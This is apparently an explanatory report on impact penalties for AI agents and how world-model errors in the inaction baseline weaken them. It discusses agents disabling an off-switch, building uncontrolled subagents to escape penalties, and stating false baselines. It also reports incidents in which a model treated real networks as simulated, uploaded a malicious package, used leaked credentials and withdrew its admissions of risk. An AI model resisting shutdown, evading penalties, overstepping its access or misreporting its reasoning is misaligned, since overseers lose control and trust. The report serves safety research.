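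The same mistake grows during an inaction rollout. In the greenhouse records, an idle hour is nine times as likely in calm weather as in a storm. Suppose the weather stays the same throughout the rollout, and the model treats each simulated no-op as new evidence of calm weather. Its estimate of the chance of a storm is 10% after one no-op, 1.2% after two and 0.14% after three. Its prediction of damage falls from 4.8% in the first hour to 2.3% in the second and 2.0% in the third, while the true rate stays at 16%.

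Standard reinforcement learning avoids this error because its formulas use the action only to select a distribution, not as evidence about hidden facts. The error is a risk for agents made from models of other people's behavior. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) treats it as one reason a model that predicts a capable expert may not make an equally capable agent. The risk is smaller when the observations reveal the hidden fact. For example, if a greenhouse camera shows trees bending in the wind, an idle hour adds little evidence about the wind.

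### A model can be right about everything the agent does

An agent normally finds errors in its model by acting and comparing the result with the forecast. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, prove that this can leave a large error uncorrected forever. In their example, each of three actions leads to either a good state worth c or a bad state worth 0. Action 0 always leads to the bad state and action 2 always leads to the good one. Action 1 leads to the good state with a probability that could be anything from 0 to 1. The model predicts that all three lead to the bad state. The agent's planner compares only actions 0 and 1, which have equal predicted value, and breaks the tie in favor of action 0.

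The agent therefore takes action 0 in every episode, and every forecast it can check is correct, but it still loses c each time. Part of the loss may come from the model's mistake about action 1, and the rest comes from the planner's failure to consider action 2. According to the theorem, it is impossible to determine from the agent's records how large each part is. For any number of episodes, any estimate has a worst-case expected error of at least c/2, which is no better than always guessing the midpoint.

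If action 1 is the no-op, the theorem applies to a predicted baseline. The model assigns inaction a value of 0, but the true value could be anything up to c, and the records would look the same whatever it is. Accuracy on the agent's own behavior therefore can't show that the baseline is correct.

Zhu and colleagues also built 400 pairs of small simulated worlds that shared a learned model and a record of behavior but differed in one action the agent had not taken. A method for attributing the loss was right 50.25% of the time using the record alone, which is about chance, and every time when given evidence about the untried action. The theorem therefore supports trying the missing action, for example by inserting no-ops at random.

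The errors that survive in this way probably make inaction look worse for the task than it is. If the model had predicted that the no-op leads to the good state, the planner would have chosen it and observed the actual result, so errors that make inaction look good tend to get corrected. The baseline will then tend to be too low for auxiliary goals that resemble the task, and a penalty on power gains will count ordinary behavior as a gain. For goals unrelated to the task, such as keeping a vase intact, the agent has no such reason to try the no-op, so errors in either direction can last.

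### Questions that contradict the data

Suppose the greenhouse robot has never once been idle in a storm. The probability that its baseline needs is defined as a ratio:

P(damage | ∅, storm) = P(damage, ∅, storm) / P(∅, storm)

If the model has learned that the robot is never idle in a storm, the ratio's numerator and denominator are both zero, so the result is undefined. Any probability, whether 1% or 99%, satisfies the definition, and training can't choose among them because no example tests the answer.

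This error has no typical direction because it depends on whatever else shapes the model's output, such as its architecture or random starting weights. A model that assigns at least a small probability to every possibility avoids dividing by zero, but it may then infer the wrong reason for the robot being idle. For example, if the most likely reason under the model is that lightning has struck the greenhouse, the model will predict extensive broken glass.

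A model can still predict the outcome of inaction correctly if it has learned how the parts of the world work. Nam and colleagues identify a favorable case, in which each part of the next state depends on only a few variables, and the values of those variables occurred together in training even if the whole situation did not. For example, whether a pane breaks depends on the wind and the shutters. If the records include strong winds with the shutters open, perhaps from the minutes before the robot reached them, they contain the data needed to predict what would happen to the pane if the robot did nothing for an hour in a storm. But the model must also have learned that the robot affects the glass only through the shutters, and fitting the records doesn't guarantee that.

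### Language models as world models

Language models bring knowledge from outside the agent's own experience, so they might fill such gaps. In *How to Train Your World Model*, Ashok, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) measured how well these models predict the results of actions in five text environments: two household or adventure games, a shopping site, a negotiation and a game of bluffing. They tested four models in each environment, for a total of 20 settings. In each setting, the agent proposed up to five actions, the world model predicted the result of each, and the agent took the one whose predicted result it rated highest.

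One of the four models also graded all the predictions from 1 to 10. World models with extra training on the agent's experience averaged between 3.5 and 6.4, depending on the setting. They usually helped the agent, but one agent in the bluffing game scored 0.17 without a world model and −0.52 with one that had the extra training. Perfect predictions would give a score of 1. The world model in that game had to predict the other players and a judge. On the shopping site, a world model without the extra training lowered another agent's score from 0.90 to 0.60.

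An alternative is to look up similar past steps and show them to the language model. Extra training was more useful than this search in 15 of the 20 settings. Ashok and colleagues traced part of the difference to the search missing more than 30% of the experience it should have found. Their improved version first finds similar observations, then ranks the results by how similar the actions are. Combining training and search achieved 77% of the benefit of perfect predictions, compared with 60% for the next best method.

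These figures cover the actions that agents propose, which seldom include a no-op, so they are probably optimistic for a baseline. If the stored experience contains no idle step in a similar situation, even the improved search can only return steps in which the agent acted, and the prediction for inaction will tend to resemble the result of acting.

### Training on actions the agent did not take

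Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, use the term "counterfactual collapse" for when a model represents the futures of two actions almost identically even though their consequences differ. This often happens when the futures look alike at first, as when a robot pushes an object it can't see. If this happens with an action and the no-op, the action's measured impact is close to zero.

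Their remedy starts several action sequences from the same point and compares the predicted futures. Training pushes two predictions apart if their real outcomes differ and pulls them together if the outcomes match. In a task with hidden objects, the success rate was 74.6%, compared with 65.1% for the best of five other designs. In a maze of identical-looking corridors, it rose from 67.3% to 78.9%. In a kitchen task, the share of failures in which the planner had chosen an overrated plan fell from 18.4% to 9.7%. The method requires the real outcomes of the alternatives, which the researchers took from the simulator.

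To obtain the outcomes of alternative actions, Xu and colleagues altered successful robot demonstrations from some moment onward, for example by releasing an object too early, and ran the altered versions. They then trained the model on the results, and its predictions of success for failing sequences fell from 80% to between 30% and 43% across four training runs.

The kind of data mattered more than the amount. With the number of failures held equal, the altered demonstrations produced a gap of 0.124 between the predicted values of successful and failing actions, while ordinary failures from the robot's own policy produced a gap of 0.014. A model seems to learn an action's effects mainly from examples of different actions taken from the same starting point, and it would need the same kind of data to predict the effects of a no-op.

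The improvement carried over in part to two sets of tasks without altered demonstrations and hardly at all to a third. The share of successful sequences that the model wrongly predicted to fail also rose from 31% to 38%, so some of the drop in optimism came from a general shift toward pessimism. In a baseline, this shift would replace an overestimate with an underestimate.

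## Predicting the agent's own later behaviour and people's responses

A no-op lasts one time step, but its value depends on everything that happens afterward. The agent can act again after the no-op, and people may repair an idle machine, restart it or switch it off. A world model that predicts objects and weather perfectly can therefore still get the baseline wrong if it mispredicts what the agent or people will do.

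### The price of disabling an off-switch

Turner and colleagues use an off-switch example to show how much the penalty depends on the agent's assumed next move. The agent shuts down permanently unless it disables the switch within two time steps. The only auxiliary goal is to stay on, which earns 1 per step. Disabling the switch at the first step is therefore worth 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at their default γ of 0.996.

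AUP compares this with Q(s, ∅), the value of one no-op followed by the best possible pursuit of the auxiliary goal. After one no-op, the best way to stay on is to disable the switch at the second step. The baseline is therefore γ/(1 − γ), or 249, and the penalty is only 1:

1/(1 − γ) − γ/(1 − γ) = 1

This calculation includes no reward for the step spent waiting. The agent is still on during that step, so if it also earned a reward of 1 then, the penalty would be 0.

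At the second step, a no-op leads to shutdown, so disabling the switch then would incur a penalty of about 250. The agent avoids this penalty by disabling the switch one step earlier. An inaction rollout removes this loophole because it assumes that the agent keeps doing nothing. The baseline is then shutdown, with a value of 0, and the penalty is 250 at either step.

In this example the shutdown is certain, but a real agent would have to predict whether its operators will switch it off. If its model gives shutdown after continued inaction a probability p, and the agent otherwise stays on indefinitely, then

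penalty for disabling the switch = 250 − 250 · (1 − p) = 250p

If an agent underestimates p, the probability that its operators would switch it off, its penalty for avoiding correction is too small. If p is 90% but the agent's model predicts 10%, the penalty is 25 instead of 225.

An error of this kind can change what the agent does. Suppose it has to disable the switch to reach a goal worth 1, λ is 0.67, and the scale is about 250. Reaching the goal ends the episode, which brings a penalty of 0.67. Disabling the switch adds another 0.67p. The agent disables the switch if 1 − 0.67 − 0.67p is positive, which is the case whenever its model's estimate of p is below about 0.49.

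Data on p are hard to get. An agent that has run without interruption has no record of its own shutdown, so an estimate from its history alone would be close to zero. The estimate matters for a wide range of tasks. Turner (2022) proves in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that in many settings most reward functions have an optimal policy that avoids deactivation.

### Which agents left the switch alone

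Turner and colleagues tested this in a gridworld called Correction. An indicator turns yellow one step before shutdown and red when shutdown happens. The agent can't reach its goal without disabling the off-switch, so ideally it leaves the switch alone and never finishes the task.

| Agent | What the penalty compares | Left the switch alone? |
|---|---|---|
| AUP planner | No-op rollouts from the latest step, changes in both directions | Yes |
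| Inaction AUP | No-op rollout from the start, changes in both directions | Yes |
| Model-free AUP | One no-op, then pursuit of the auxiliary goal | No |
| Starting-state AUP | The starting state, changes in both directions | No |
| Decrease-only AUP | No-op rollouts from the latest step, decreases only | No |
| Relative reachability | No-op rollout from the start, decreases only | No |
| Standard agent | No penalty | No |

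The agents penalised only for decreases in attainable utility failed the shutdown test, even though their rollouts included the shutdown, because avoiding shutdown only increases attainable utility. A penalty on power gains would count the whole increase. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass the test if it used the stepwise baseline and counted both increases and decreases.

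Starting-state AUP failed because the agent was on at the start, so staying on doesn't count as a change but accepting the shutdown counts as a large one. Starting-state and model-free AUP left the switch alone only when λ was above 1. The penalty then outweighs the reward for reaching the goal, so the agent has no reason to touch the switch.

Rollout length did not affect these results as long as the rollout covered the relevant events. This was easy to ensure when the shutdown came within two steps, but operators may take much longer to react, and a penalty that compares only the last states would miss any shutdown after the rollout ends. The version by Krakovna and colleagues, which sums over the whole future, gives a penalty of 250 · γᵀ if the shutdown comes after T no-ops. That is 248 for 2 steps, 167 for 100 steps and 4.5 for 1,000 steps, which take less than two minutes at ten steps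 a second.

### The jump and the open door

Rollouts solve the off-switch problem by assuming that the agent never acts again. This forecast is poor when an action needs a follow-up. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a jump, where the agent in the rollout takes off but can't prepare for its landing.

For example, a goal might be worth 10 if the robot is undamaged and 2 if it lands badly. At takeoff, the model predicts a value of 10 for standing still and 2 for jumping and then going limp, so the penalty is 8, although the robot would in fact land safely. In midair, the no-op leads to a bad landing, so the baseline is 2. Preparing to land raises the value to 10, which adds another 8 if the penalty is absolute. The total penalty for a harmless jump is therefore 16, or 8 if only decreases are penalised.

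A related problem arises in the shopping example, where an open door lets in the wind that breaks a vase. In the rollout, the agent never closes the door, and once the door is actually open, the penalty gives the agent no reason to close it. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that rollouts miss some of the delayed effects they were meant to catch.

Closing the door even adds to an absolute penalty, because it saves a vase that would otherwise break. The table shows the total penalty if the vase is worth 10 intact and 6 broken, and the wind breaks it during the first no-op after the door opens. Decrease-only penalties are in parentheses.

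| What the model assumes | Opens the door and closes it | Opens the door and leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| One no-op, then pursuit of the auxiliary goal | 4 (0) | 0 (0) |
| No-ops after both the action and the baseline | 8 (4) | 4 (4) |
| The agent's own policy after the action, no-ops in the baseline | 4 (0) | 4 (4) |
| No-ops since the start of the episode | 0 (0) | 4 (4) at each step after the vase breaks |

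The first row has the same flaw as the off-switch calculation. Opening the door incurs no penalty because the agent could still close it, and leaving it open incurs none because by then the vase breaks by default, so the agent is never penalised for the broken vase.

### Rollouts with the agent's own policy

Lindner and colleagues suggest replacing the no-ops after the agent's action with a different policy, such as the agent's current one, while keeping inaction as the baseline. The model would then predict that the robot lands on its feet and, if its policy includes closing doors, that it closes the door.

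Keeping the no-ops in the baseline matters. If both branches followed the agent's own policy after the first step, an agent that intends to disable its off-switch would do so one step later in the baseline, and the penalty would again be close to zero.

A rollout with the agent's own policy requires the agent to have a complete world model and also to predict its own choices, and small errors add up. If the model predicts each choice correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets 20 choices in a row right only 36% of the time. The prediction is also circular, because the penalty depends on the agent's later actions, which themselves depend on the penalty. While the agent is still learning, the penalty for the same action in the same state changes whenever the agent's policy changes.

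The agent can now also receive a penalty for doing nothing. If it is going to break a vase in 20 steps, then at every step until it does, the model predicts a broken vase in the action branch but not in the baseline. The agent therefore receives the penalty about 20 times, including at steps where it takes a no-op. A designer could instead calculate a single penalty at the start of the episode, but the agent would then have to predict its own behaviour for the whole episode.

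An agent that plans to close the door may not do it. With the decrease-only penalty in the third row, opening the door has a penalty of 0 if the model predicts that the agent will close it. Once the door is open, closing it and leaving it open both have a penalty of 0, and leaving it open is quicker. An agent that replans at every step would therefore leave it open, contrary to the model's prediction, and the vase would break with a total penalty of 0.

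A plan is time-inconsistent if it looks best now but stops looking best later. Armstrong (2020), in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, explains that penalties such as AUP are time-inconsistent because they include an optimization over policies the agent might follow, and the agent then follows a different one.

### People who respond to an idle agent

An agent's operators eventually respond if it stays idle. If a delivery robot stops in a corridor for a second, nobody notices, but if it stands there for an hour, someone restarts it, calls a technician or sends another robot. The length of the rollout therefore determines whether the baseline includes people's responses. A model trained on short pauses has to extrapolate to long ones. The model also has to predict how people will interpret the stop, since they may ignore a robot that has finished its work but repair one that stops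 halfway.

Turner and colleagues intend the stepwise baseline to leave room for such responses. Some of them belong there, such as operators switching the agent off to correct it. But others make the agent's damage look inevitable. Suppose that the operators would replace an idle robot with another one, which would break the vase with probability q. The baseline value is then 10 − 4q, and the penalty for breaking the vase is

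(10 − 4q) − 6 = 4 · (1 − q)

If q is 0.75, the penalty is 1 instead of 4. If the replacement is an identical copy, it does whatever the original would have done, so the penalty for any damage the robot does routinely is zero. These predictions are correct, but the penalty no longer discourages the damage.

Armstrong and Levinstein faced this problem because their baseline is an AI that never starts, and its engineers would probably try again. They suggest making the AI disregard future attempts to turn it on. They also suggest sealing it in a box so that people can't see whether it is running. The box is meant to ensure that any visible difference comes from the AI's decisions and not from people's reactions to its presence, rather than to confine the AI.

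Ignoring restarts and replacements seems sensible even though it makes the baseline less realistic, but ignoring shutdown would be a mistake because it sets p to zero in the off-switch calculation. The designer therefore has to decide which human responses to include, however accurate the world model is.

People's responses also complicate rollouts with the agent's own policy. Suppose operators leave a robot on while it is useful and switch it off with probability p when it is idle. The robot then stays on in the action branch but may be off in the baseline, so every step of ordinary work has a penalty of about 250p for the goal of staying on. If both branches continue with no-ops instead, the robot ends up idle in both, so the operators respond the same way and the difference cancels.

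### When doing nothing means a crash

For the car on the winding road, inaction leads to a crash even without any human response. A goal might be worth 10 if the car and the coffee in it are both fine, 6 if the coffee has spilled, and 0 after a crash.

| What the agent does at a bend | Absolute penalty | Decrease-only penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Steers and keeps the coffee upright | 10 | 0 |
| Steers and spills the coffee | 6 | 0 |
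| Does nothing and crashes | 0 | 0 |

The decrease-only penalty does not apply to the spill, and the absolute penalty even encourages it, since a spill brings the outcome closer to the crash. The absolute penalty also penalizes the agent for steering at every bend, which adds up to 200 over 20 bends. If the designer lowers λ enough for the agent to drive at all, the penalty for other side effects shrinks too. A model that wrongly predicted that the car would stay on the road would do better here, because the penalty would be 0 for steering and 4 for spilling the coffee.

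An inaction baseline that begins with the car parked avoids the problem, because a parked car doesn't crash. But Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent may take over from a human driver while the car is moving, and then doing nothing from the start also ends in a crash. They argue that the baseline should be a safe policy, perhaps one designed by experts for the task. For a car, that might mean slowing down and stopping at the side of the road. Designing such a policy takes time and isn't always feasible, and they regard the problem as unsolved for tasks that need continuous control.

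Krakovna and colleagues instead want the baseline to describe what happens by default, whether or not it is safe. This works well for a gust of wind or a person eating sushi, but badly for a crash that would happen only because the agent is at the wheel and stops steering. For tasks like driving, a safe fallback seems better, although the model then has to predict the results of a sequence of actions.

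### Building a subagent and then doing nothing

Armstrong argued in a series of posts in 2020 that an agent could avoid penalties by getting something else to act for it, since the stepwise penalty for a no-op is always zero. His example in *Appendix* is a robot that earns its reward by reaching a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters, which represent great power and permanently allow a robot to go anywhere. The auxiliary goal is to stand on a red button that the robot can reach only by teleporting, so its attainable utility rises as it approaches a teleporter. If the penalty is heavy enough, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always staying exactly two moves from the nearest teleporter.

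Now suppose the robot can build a second robot, a subagent, from parts nearby. It builds the subagent without getting any closer to a teleporter, so its attainable utility stays the same. After that it does nothing, and its penalty is zero forever. The subagent walks to a teleporter, gains the power that the penalty was meant to prevent, and goes to the blue button. It can carry the first robot there if the reward requires that.

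Switching the subagent on could still carry a penalty. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong avoids this by having the agent program the subagent to wait two turns before doing as it pleases. If the agent pursued its auxiliary goal immediately, it would succeed just as well as before, so the one-step comparison shows no difference. The prediction is accurate for an agent that starts pursuing the auxiliary goal, but the real agent never does.

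One reply in the discussion of *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* is that the subagent's impact is just another delayed effect, which a one-step comparison misses with or without subagents. An inaction rollout would include the subagent's later actions. The designer could also choose auxiliary goals that reward an event regardless of who causes it, such as the red button being pressed, so that the subagent's actions change the value of those goals. This reply depends on the model predicting the subagent well. If the model predicts that a newly built robot will stand still, the rollout also shows no impact.

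Armstrong agrees that rollouts help, but not that they solve the problem. If the rollout policy involves any action, the agent can program the subagent to behave well as long as the agent follows that policy, and to do anything it wants otherwise. The subagent then behaves well in the rollout but is unconstrained in reality, where the agent does nothing. This trick fails if the rollout consists of no-ops, because the subagent can't distinguish the rollout from reality. It also fails if the rollout uses the agent's actual policy, which by then is also to do nothing.

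With no-op rollouts, the stepwise baseline effectively becomes an inaction baseline from the moment the agent creates the subagent. According to Armstrong, a penalty on losing abilities still works under that baseline, because the agent has to keep its abilities whether or not it has a subagent. A penalty on gaining abilities mostly fails. The agent is not allowed to go near the red button, because it could then press it, but the subagent can walk right past the button as long as it doesn't press it. The penalty therefore restricts what the subagent does, not what it could do. This is a more serious problem for penalties on power than for penalties on side effects.

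This loophole works only if the agent gives up some control over the subagent. If the subagent obeyed the agent, the agent could order it to press the red button, and the agent's attainable utility would include that option. The loophole therefore favors subagents that nobody controls.

Counting the subagent's power as well would require a definition of a subagent. Armstrong doubts that such a definition exists, and compares the subagent with a boulder rolling past the button. Neither can turn, the boulder because of its momentum and the subagent because of its program, so it is unclear why only the subagent "could" have pressed the button. The other side of the discussion answers that the designer needs no such definition, only auxiliary goals that register any departure from the starting state. Armstrong responds that penalizing the construction of the subagent isn't enough, because the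 penalty must also be larger than the penalty for every other useful plan. Incurring it once and then staying inactive forever may well give the smallest total penalty.

That response is more convincing in the winding road example. An agent that drives under an absolute penalty incurs it at every bend, while an agent that builds a driver and then sits still incurs it only once. Participants on both sides of the discussion accept that such repeated penalties can make building a subagent worthwhile.

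Armstrong claims more generally that an agent can lower its measured power without a subagent, by restricting its own future actions. A robot that makes itself unable to turn while walking can pass close to the red button, because the model correctly predicts that it couldn't reach the button from there. In reply to the teleporter example, Turner called this gap between measured and actual power the main open problem in impact measurement.

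These examples are thought experiments in small worlds with one auxiliary goal. Armstrong acknowledges that a large set of goals would impose many more constraints on the subagent, but expects a capable agent to find a way to satisfy them.

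## Mispredictions that serve the agent

A false baseline can lower an agent's penalty by luck. For example, if the agent keeps breaking vases, a model that ignores its action input will predict broken vases even under inaction, and the penalty disappears. The penalty did not cause this mistake, because the same model trained on the same data would make it even with the penalty weight λ set to zero. A self-serving misprediction arises because it lowers the penalty, so it would not occur with λ at zero.

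More data on inaction will usually shrink an accidental error, but it may not shrink one that lowers the agent's penalty, because whatever produced that error keeps operating as long as there is a penalty to avoid.

Planning can let an agent benefit even from unbiased prediction errors. Wang and colleagues note that an optimizer can favor actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. All actions in one state share the same baseline, so an agent can't exploit baseline errors by choosing among those actions, but it can by choosing which state to act in. Suppose breaking any one of ten vases would save the agent the same amount of time. The correct penalty is 4 for each vase, and the predicted baselines have independent errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The most underestimated of the ten baselines is on average about 1.5 too low, so the agent breaks that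 vase and receives a penalty of about 2.5.

The penalty could also cause the error itself, in three ways. Training could reinforce a false baseline. A language-model agent could persuade itself that the harm would have happened anyway or that nothing real is at stake. And an agent with other aims could state a baseline it doesn't believe.

### How training could reinforce a false baseline

This requires that the penalized reward adjusts the weights that predict the baseline. Let b be the predicted value of inaction, and θ one of the weights that determine b. The agent breaks a vase, which leaves a state worth 6, while the model correctly predicts 10 for inaction. With λ = 0.5, the penalized reward is

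J = R − 0.5 · (b − 6)

so the agent loses 2. If b were lower by 1, the agent would lose 0.5 less, which means that dJ/db = −0.5. By the chain rule,

dJ/dθ = −0.5 · db/dθ

Training that raises the agent's objective J moves the model's parameters θ in the direction of dJ/dθ, which lowers the predicted baseline b. If b is itself the model's only weight and the learning rate is 0.1, each update lowers b by 0.05. After 80 updates, the prediction has fallen from 10 to 6 and the penalty is 0, but the agent still breaks the vase.

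If the action instead raises the value to 14, an absolute penalty or a penalty on power gains pushes b up from 10 to 14. In both cases, b moves toward the outcome of the agent's action.

Now suppose the designer trains the predictor only on prediction error. Let B be the value that actually follows when the agent does nothing. The loss and its gradient are

L = ½ · (b − B)²

dL/dθ = (b − B) · db/dθ

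This gradient contains neither the task reward nor λ, and it is zero when the prediction is correct. The designer also has to make the penalized reward treat b as a fixed number (a stop-gradient), so that the penalty contributes nothing to the update of θ. Turner and colleagues met this condition, since their Q-values came from the auxiliary rewards alone, and in SafeLife they froze the Q-network before introducing the penalty.

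A designer might also train one set of weights on both objectives. Let c be the weight on prediction error, p the share of steps that show what follows inaction, and q the share of steps on which the agent breaks a vase. The two pressures balance at

b = B − (q · λ)/(p · c)

unless b reaches 6 first, where the penalty is already 0. With c = 1, λ = 0.5 and both shares at 10%, the model predicts 9.5 instead of 10. If only 1% of steps show what follows inaction, the formula gives an error of 5, more than the 4 needed to remove the penalty completely. The scarcity of no-ops in a trained agent's data therefore makes this route more dangerous.

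A stop-gradient doesn't help if the prediction is text that the agent writes. Reinforcement learning for language models raises the probability of what the model wrote before a high reward, including any forecast. Suppose the agent walks through a vase, which saves time worth 1. Beforehand it writes, with probability f, that the vase is about to fall anyway, and otherwise that the vase would have stayed up. If the designer computes the penalty from that sentence, it is 0 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the expected reward is

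f · 1 + (1 − f) · (1 − 2) = 2f − 1

This rises with f whatever the vase would really have done, so training makes the false sentence more common.

Even when the model is trained only on prediction error, the penalized reward can still bias it indirectly, because the reward shapes what the agent does and therefore which no-ops it records. An agent that stood still only beside vases that were about to fall would learn a low baseline from accurate records. But for the agent to develop this habit because it lowers the penalty, training would have to credit an idle step for the smaller penalties that follow later updates to the model. Training that scores each episode separately does not do this.

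### Models trained to be useful

Designers have a reason to let reward shape the world model. When they train the model to predict accurately and then use it to earn reward, the two goals can diverge. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) named this problem. The survey *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that a model's accuracy often didn't correlate with the reward the agent earned.

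One response is to use a value-equivalent model, which predicts only what planning for the task requires. The game-playing program MuZero, for example, learns to predict rewards, values and good moves without reproducing what it observes. Wang and colleagues warn that a model sufficient for the task may leave out safety-relevant facts or alternative outcomes. For a delivery robot, what would happen to a vase beside its route after a no-op is both a safety-relevant fact and an alternative outcome. The task never depends on it, so planning does not require the model to represent it.

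This omission is accidental, but training encourages it if the designer computes the penalty from the model and also trains the model to predict the penalized reward. A model that predicts the same future for the no-op as for every other action gives every action a penalty of 0. It also correctly predicts that penalty, so its training error on the penalty is 0.

*Mismatched No More* (2021) goes further and trains the model and the policy together on one objective, which favors trajectories that are both realistic and high in reward. The model therefore learns optimistic dynamics instead of the true ones, which encourages exploration. Ordinarily, the agent can discover the error by trying the route that looked good. With an impact penalty, an optimistic model would also predict low penalties for acting. The agent would then act, and it couldn't discover this error because it would never see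 what inaction would have led to.

The realism requirement offers limited protection because it can be enforced only by comparing predictions with what actually happened. If the agent seldom does nothing, there are few real no-ops to compare against. None of this work used an impact penalty, so these consequences are inferred from the designs rather than observed in experiments.

### Agents that talk themselves out of a harm

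A language-model agent can also reach a false baseline by reasoning, even if nobody trained its forecasts on the penalized reward. This can happen only if its written reasoning affects the penalty, for example because the agent estimates its own impact before it acts. The agent's writing would not affect a separate Q-network like the one in SafeLife.

Motivated reasoning means working toward a conclusion one already wants by stressing the reasons for it and playing down those against it. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, produced motivated reasoning in Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small language model. In five settings, they used reinforcement learning to train it to comply with harmful requests or to recommend risky, safe, immediate or delayed options. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 answers per prompt and was trained on the best and the worst. They then gave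 it a "constitution" of principles calling for the opposite behavior and tested it on about 60 new prompts per setting.

In all five settings, the model followed the constitution less as training went on, and distorted the principles more to justify what it did. In one case, its reasoning was that a racist essay would be good for society because the anger it caused would raise awareness and lead to change. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, graded the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the researchers also graded 50 examples, and the two scores matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point in 46.

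The test partly encouraged this behavior, because outside the harmful-requests setting the model was prompted to give its preferred answer before working through the principles. A plainer prompt usually produced the same trend, but less smoothly. The result still matters for impact penalties because the constitution was absent from training, and the excuses appeared when an instruction conflicted with a learned habit. The same conflict could arise if a designer trained an agent on a task first and told it to limit its side effects later.

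Reasoning of this kind can persuade other models. Howe and Carroll had an untrained copy of the small model check whether each answer followed the constitution. The copy correctly rejected some answers when it saw them alone but approved them after reading the reasoning, and this happened more often as training went on. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made this mistake in at most 2 of 60 cases.

### A model that took the internet for a simulation

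Much more capable models have since discounted evidence in ways that suited their task. In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four incidents in tests where a model had to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

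In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. The model wrote throughout that its surroundings were simulated, and it treated security scanners that installed the package as scripted actors in the exercise.

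Anthropic showed the results of the model's actions one at a time to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labeled about 1% as real, described 72% as part of the simulation, and not addressed the question for the other 27%. Asking the copies directly can't explain the whole difference, since they judged at most 21% to be simulated. Some of the difference may be legitimate, because the copies hadn't seen the earlier context, which included the statement that there was no internet access.

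Further experiments make that innocent explanation less convincing. Anthropic reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the upload, adding signs that the internet was real. The model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from 11%, but it continued about 45% of the time with or without these signs. When Anthropic added a line stating that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do it.

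A second model of similar ability spent about 50,000 tokens reasoning about whether the internet was real and decided it was a replica. It read 31% of the evidence as real, compared with 66% for a fresh copy. When Anthropic replayed the deliberation, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

None of these incidents involved an impact penalty, but an agent that believed the systems were simulated would compute a penalty near zero. Suppose an action does harm worth 4 if the systems are real and none if they are simulated. An agent that assigns probability r to the systems being real calculates an expected penalty of 4r. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 for that probability, it answered 5%, which would give a penalty of 0.2. When asked why it was proceeding, it lowered the estimate to 1–2% or less, which would give a penalty of at most 0.08.

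An excuse would lower the penalty only if it changed the predicted outcome of the action or of inaction. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. In follow-up questions, the model said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that the model itself had authorization. A false belief about permission does not change the difference between acting and not acting, so the penalty would still apply.

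The claim that a harm would have happened anyway does change the baseline, but these studies offer little direct evidence of models using that excuse. Anthropic sorted the biased reasoning it found in the training of Mythos 5 into eight types, none of which was a claim about what would have happened without the model. The most common type, at 42%, was the argument that the tests wouldn't check for a violation, and "this isn't real" made up 0.5%.

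The two sets of results also differ on whether training makes the problem worse. In Howe and Carroll's experiments, motivated reasoning rose steadily during training. Anthropic found biased reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on and 2.0% late, and saw no sign that training consistently rewarded it. A likely reason for the difference is that Howe and Carroll rewarded exactly the behavior that their constitution later forbade, while most of Anthropic's training tasks had no such conflict. If so, an impact penalty that often keeps an agent from getting its reward would be more like Howe and Carroll's experiments than Anthropic's training.

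It is uncertain how often capable models act this recklessly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access. Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. In Anthropic's simulated version of the September cases, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. An automated tester was trying to provoke such actions, so all three rates are probably higher than in normal use. In every harmful run, the model had treated something about the situation as fake.

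### Stating a baseline the agent does not believe

A strategic agent would know the correct baseline but report a different one. To do this, it would need goals that the penalty obstructs, knowledge that the baseline it reports determines the penalty, and a private forecast to plan with. If the designer reads the baseline directly from the agent's planning model, the agent has no separate report to falsify.

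When the agent does make a statement, it can benefit from lying. If λ is 0.5, reporting 6 instead of 10 for the intact vase reduces the agent's penalty by 2. If it would lose 20 by getting caught, the lie is worthwhile whenever the chance of detection is below 10%. That chance may well be low, because nobody observes what would have followed the no-op at that step.

The evidence that models do this is thin. Anthropic interrupted the Mythos 5 transcript at many points to ask whether the model's actions might be causing real harm. The model admitted the possibility in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when the question described the answer as a private note that operators wouldn't read. When it admitted some risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions 7% of the time.

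Anthropic also used a tool that turns a model's internal activations into sentences. For 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the tool's output indicated that the surroundings were real. For 4% of the follow-up answers that denied harm, the output described the model as rationalizing. But the output can include made-up details, and a phrase such as "building a justification" may just describe the text the model was writing. Anthropic considers these results only weakly suggestive.

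It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide what the models had done. Nobody in these studies observed a model misstating a baseline to protect its own aims, so the claim that one would is an inference from models' ability to say different things to different audiences.

### Forest carbon credits

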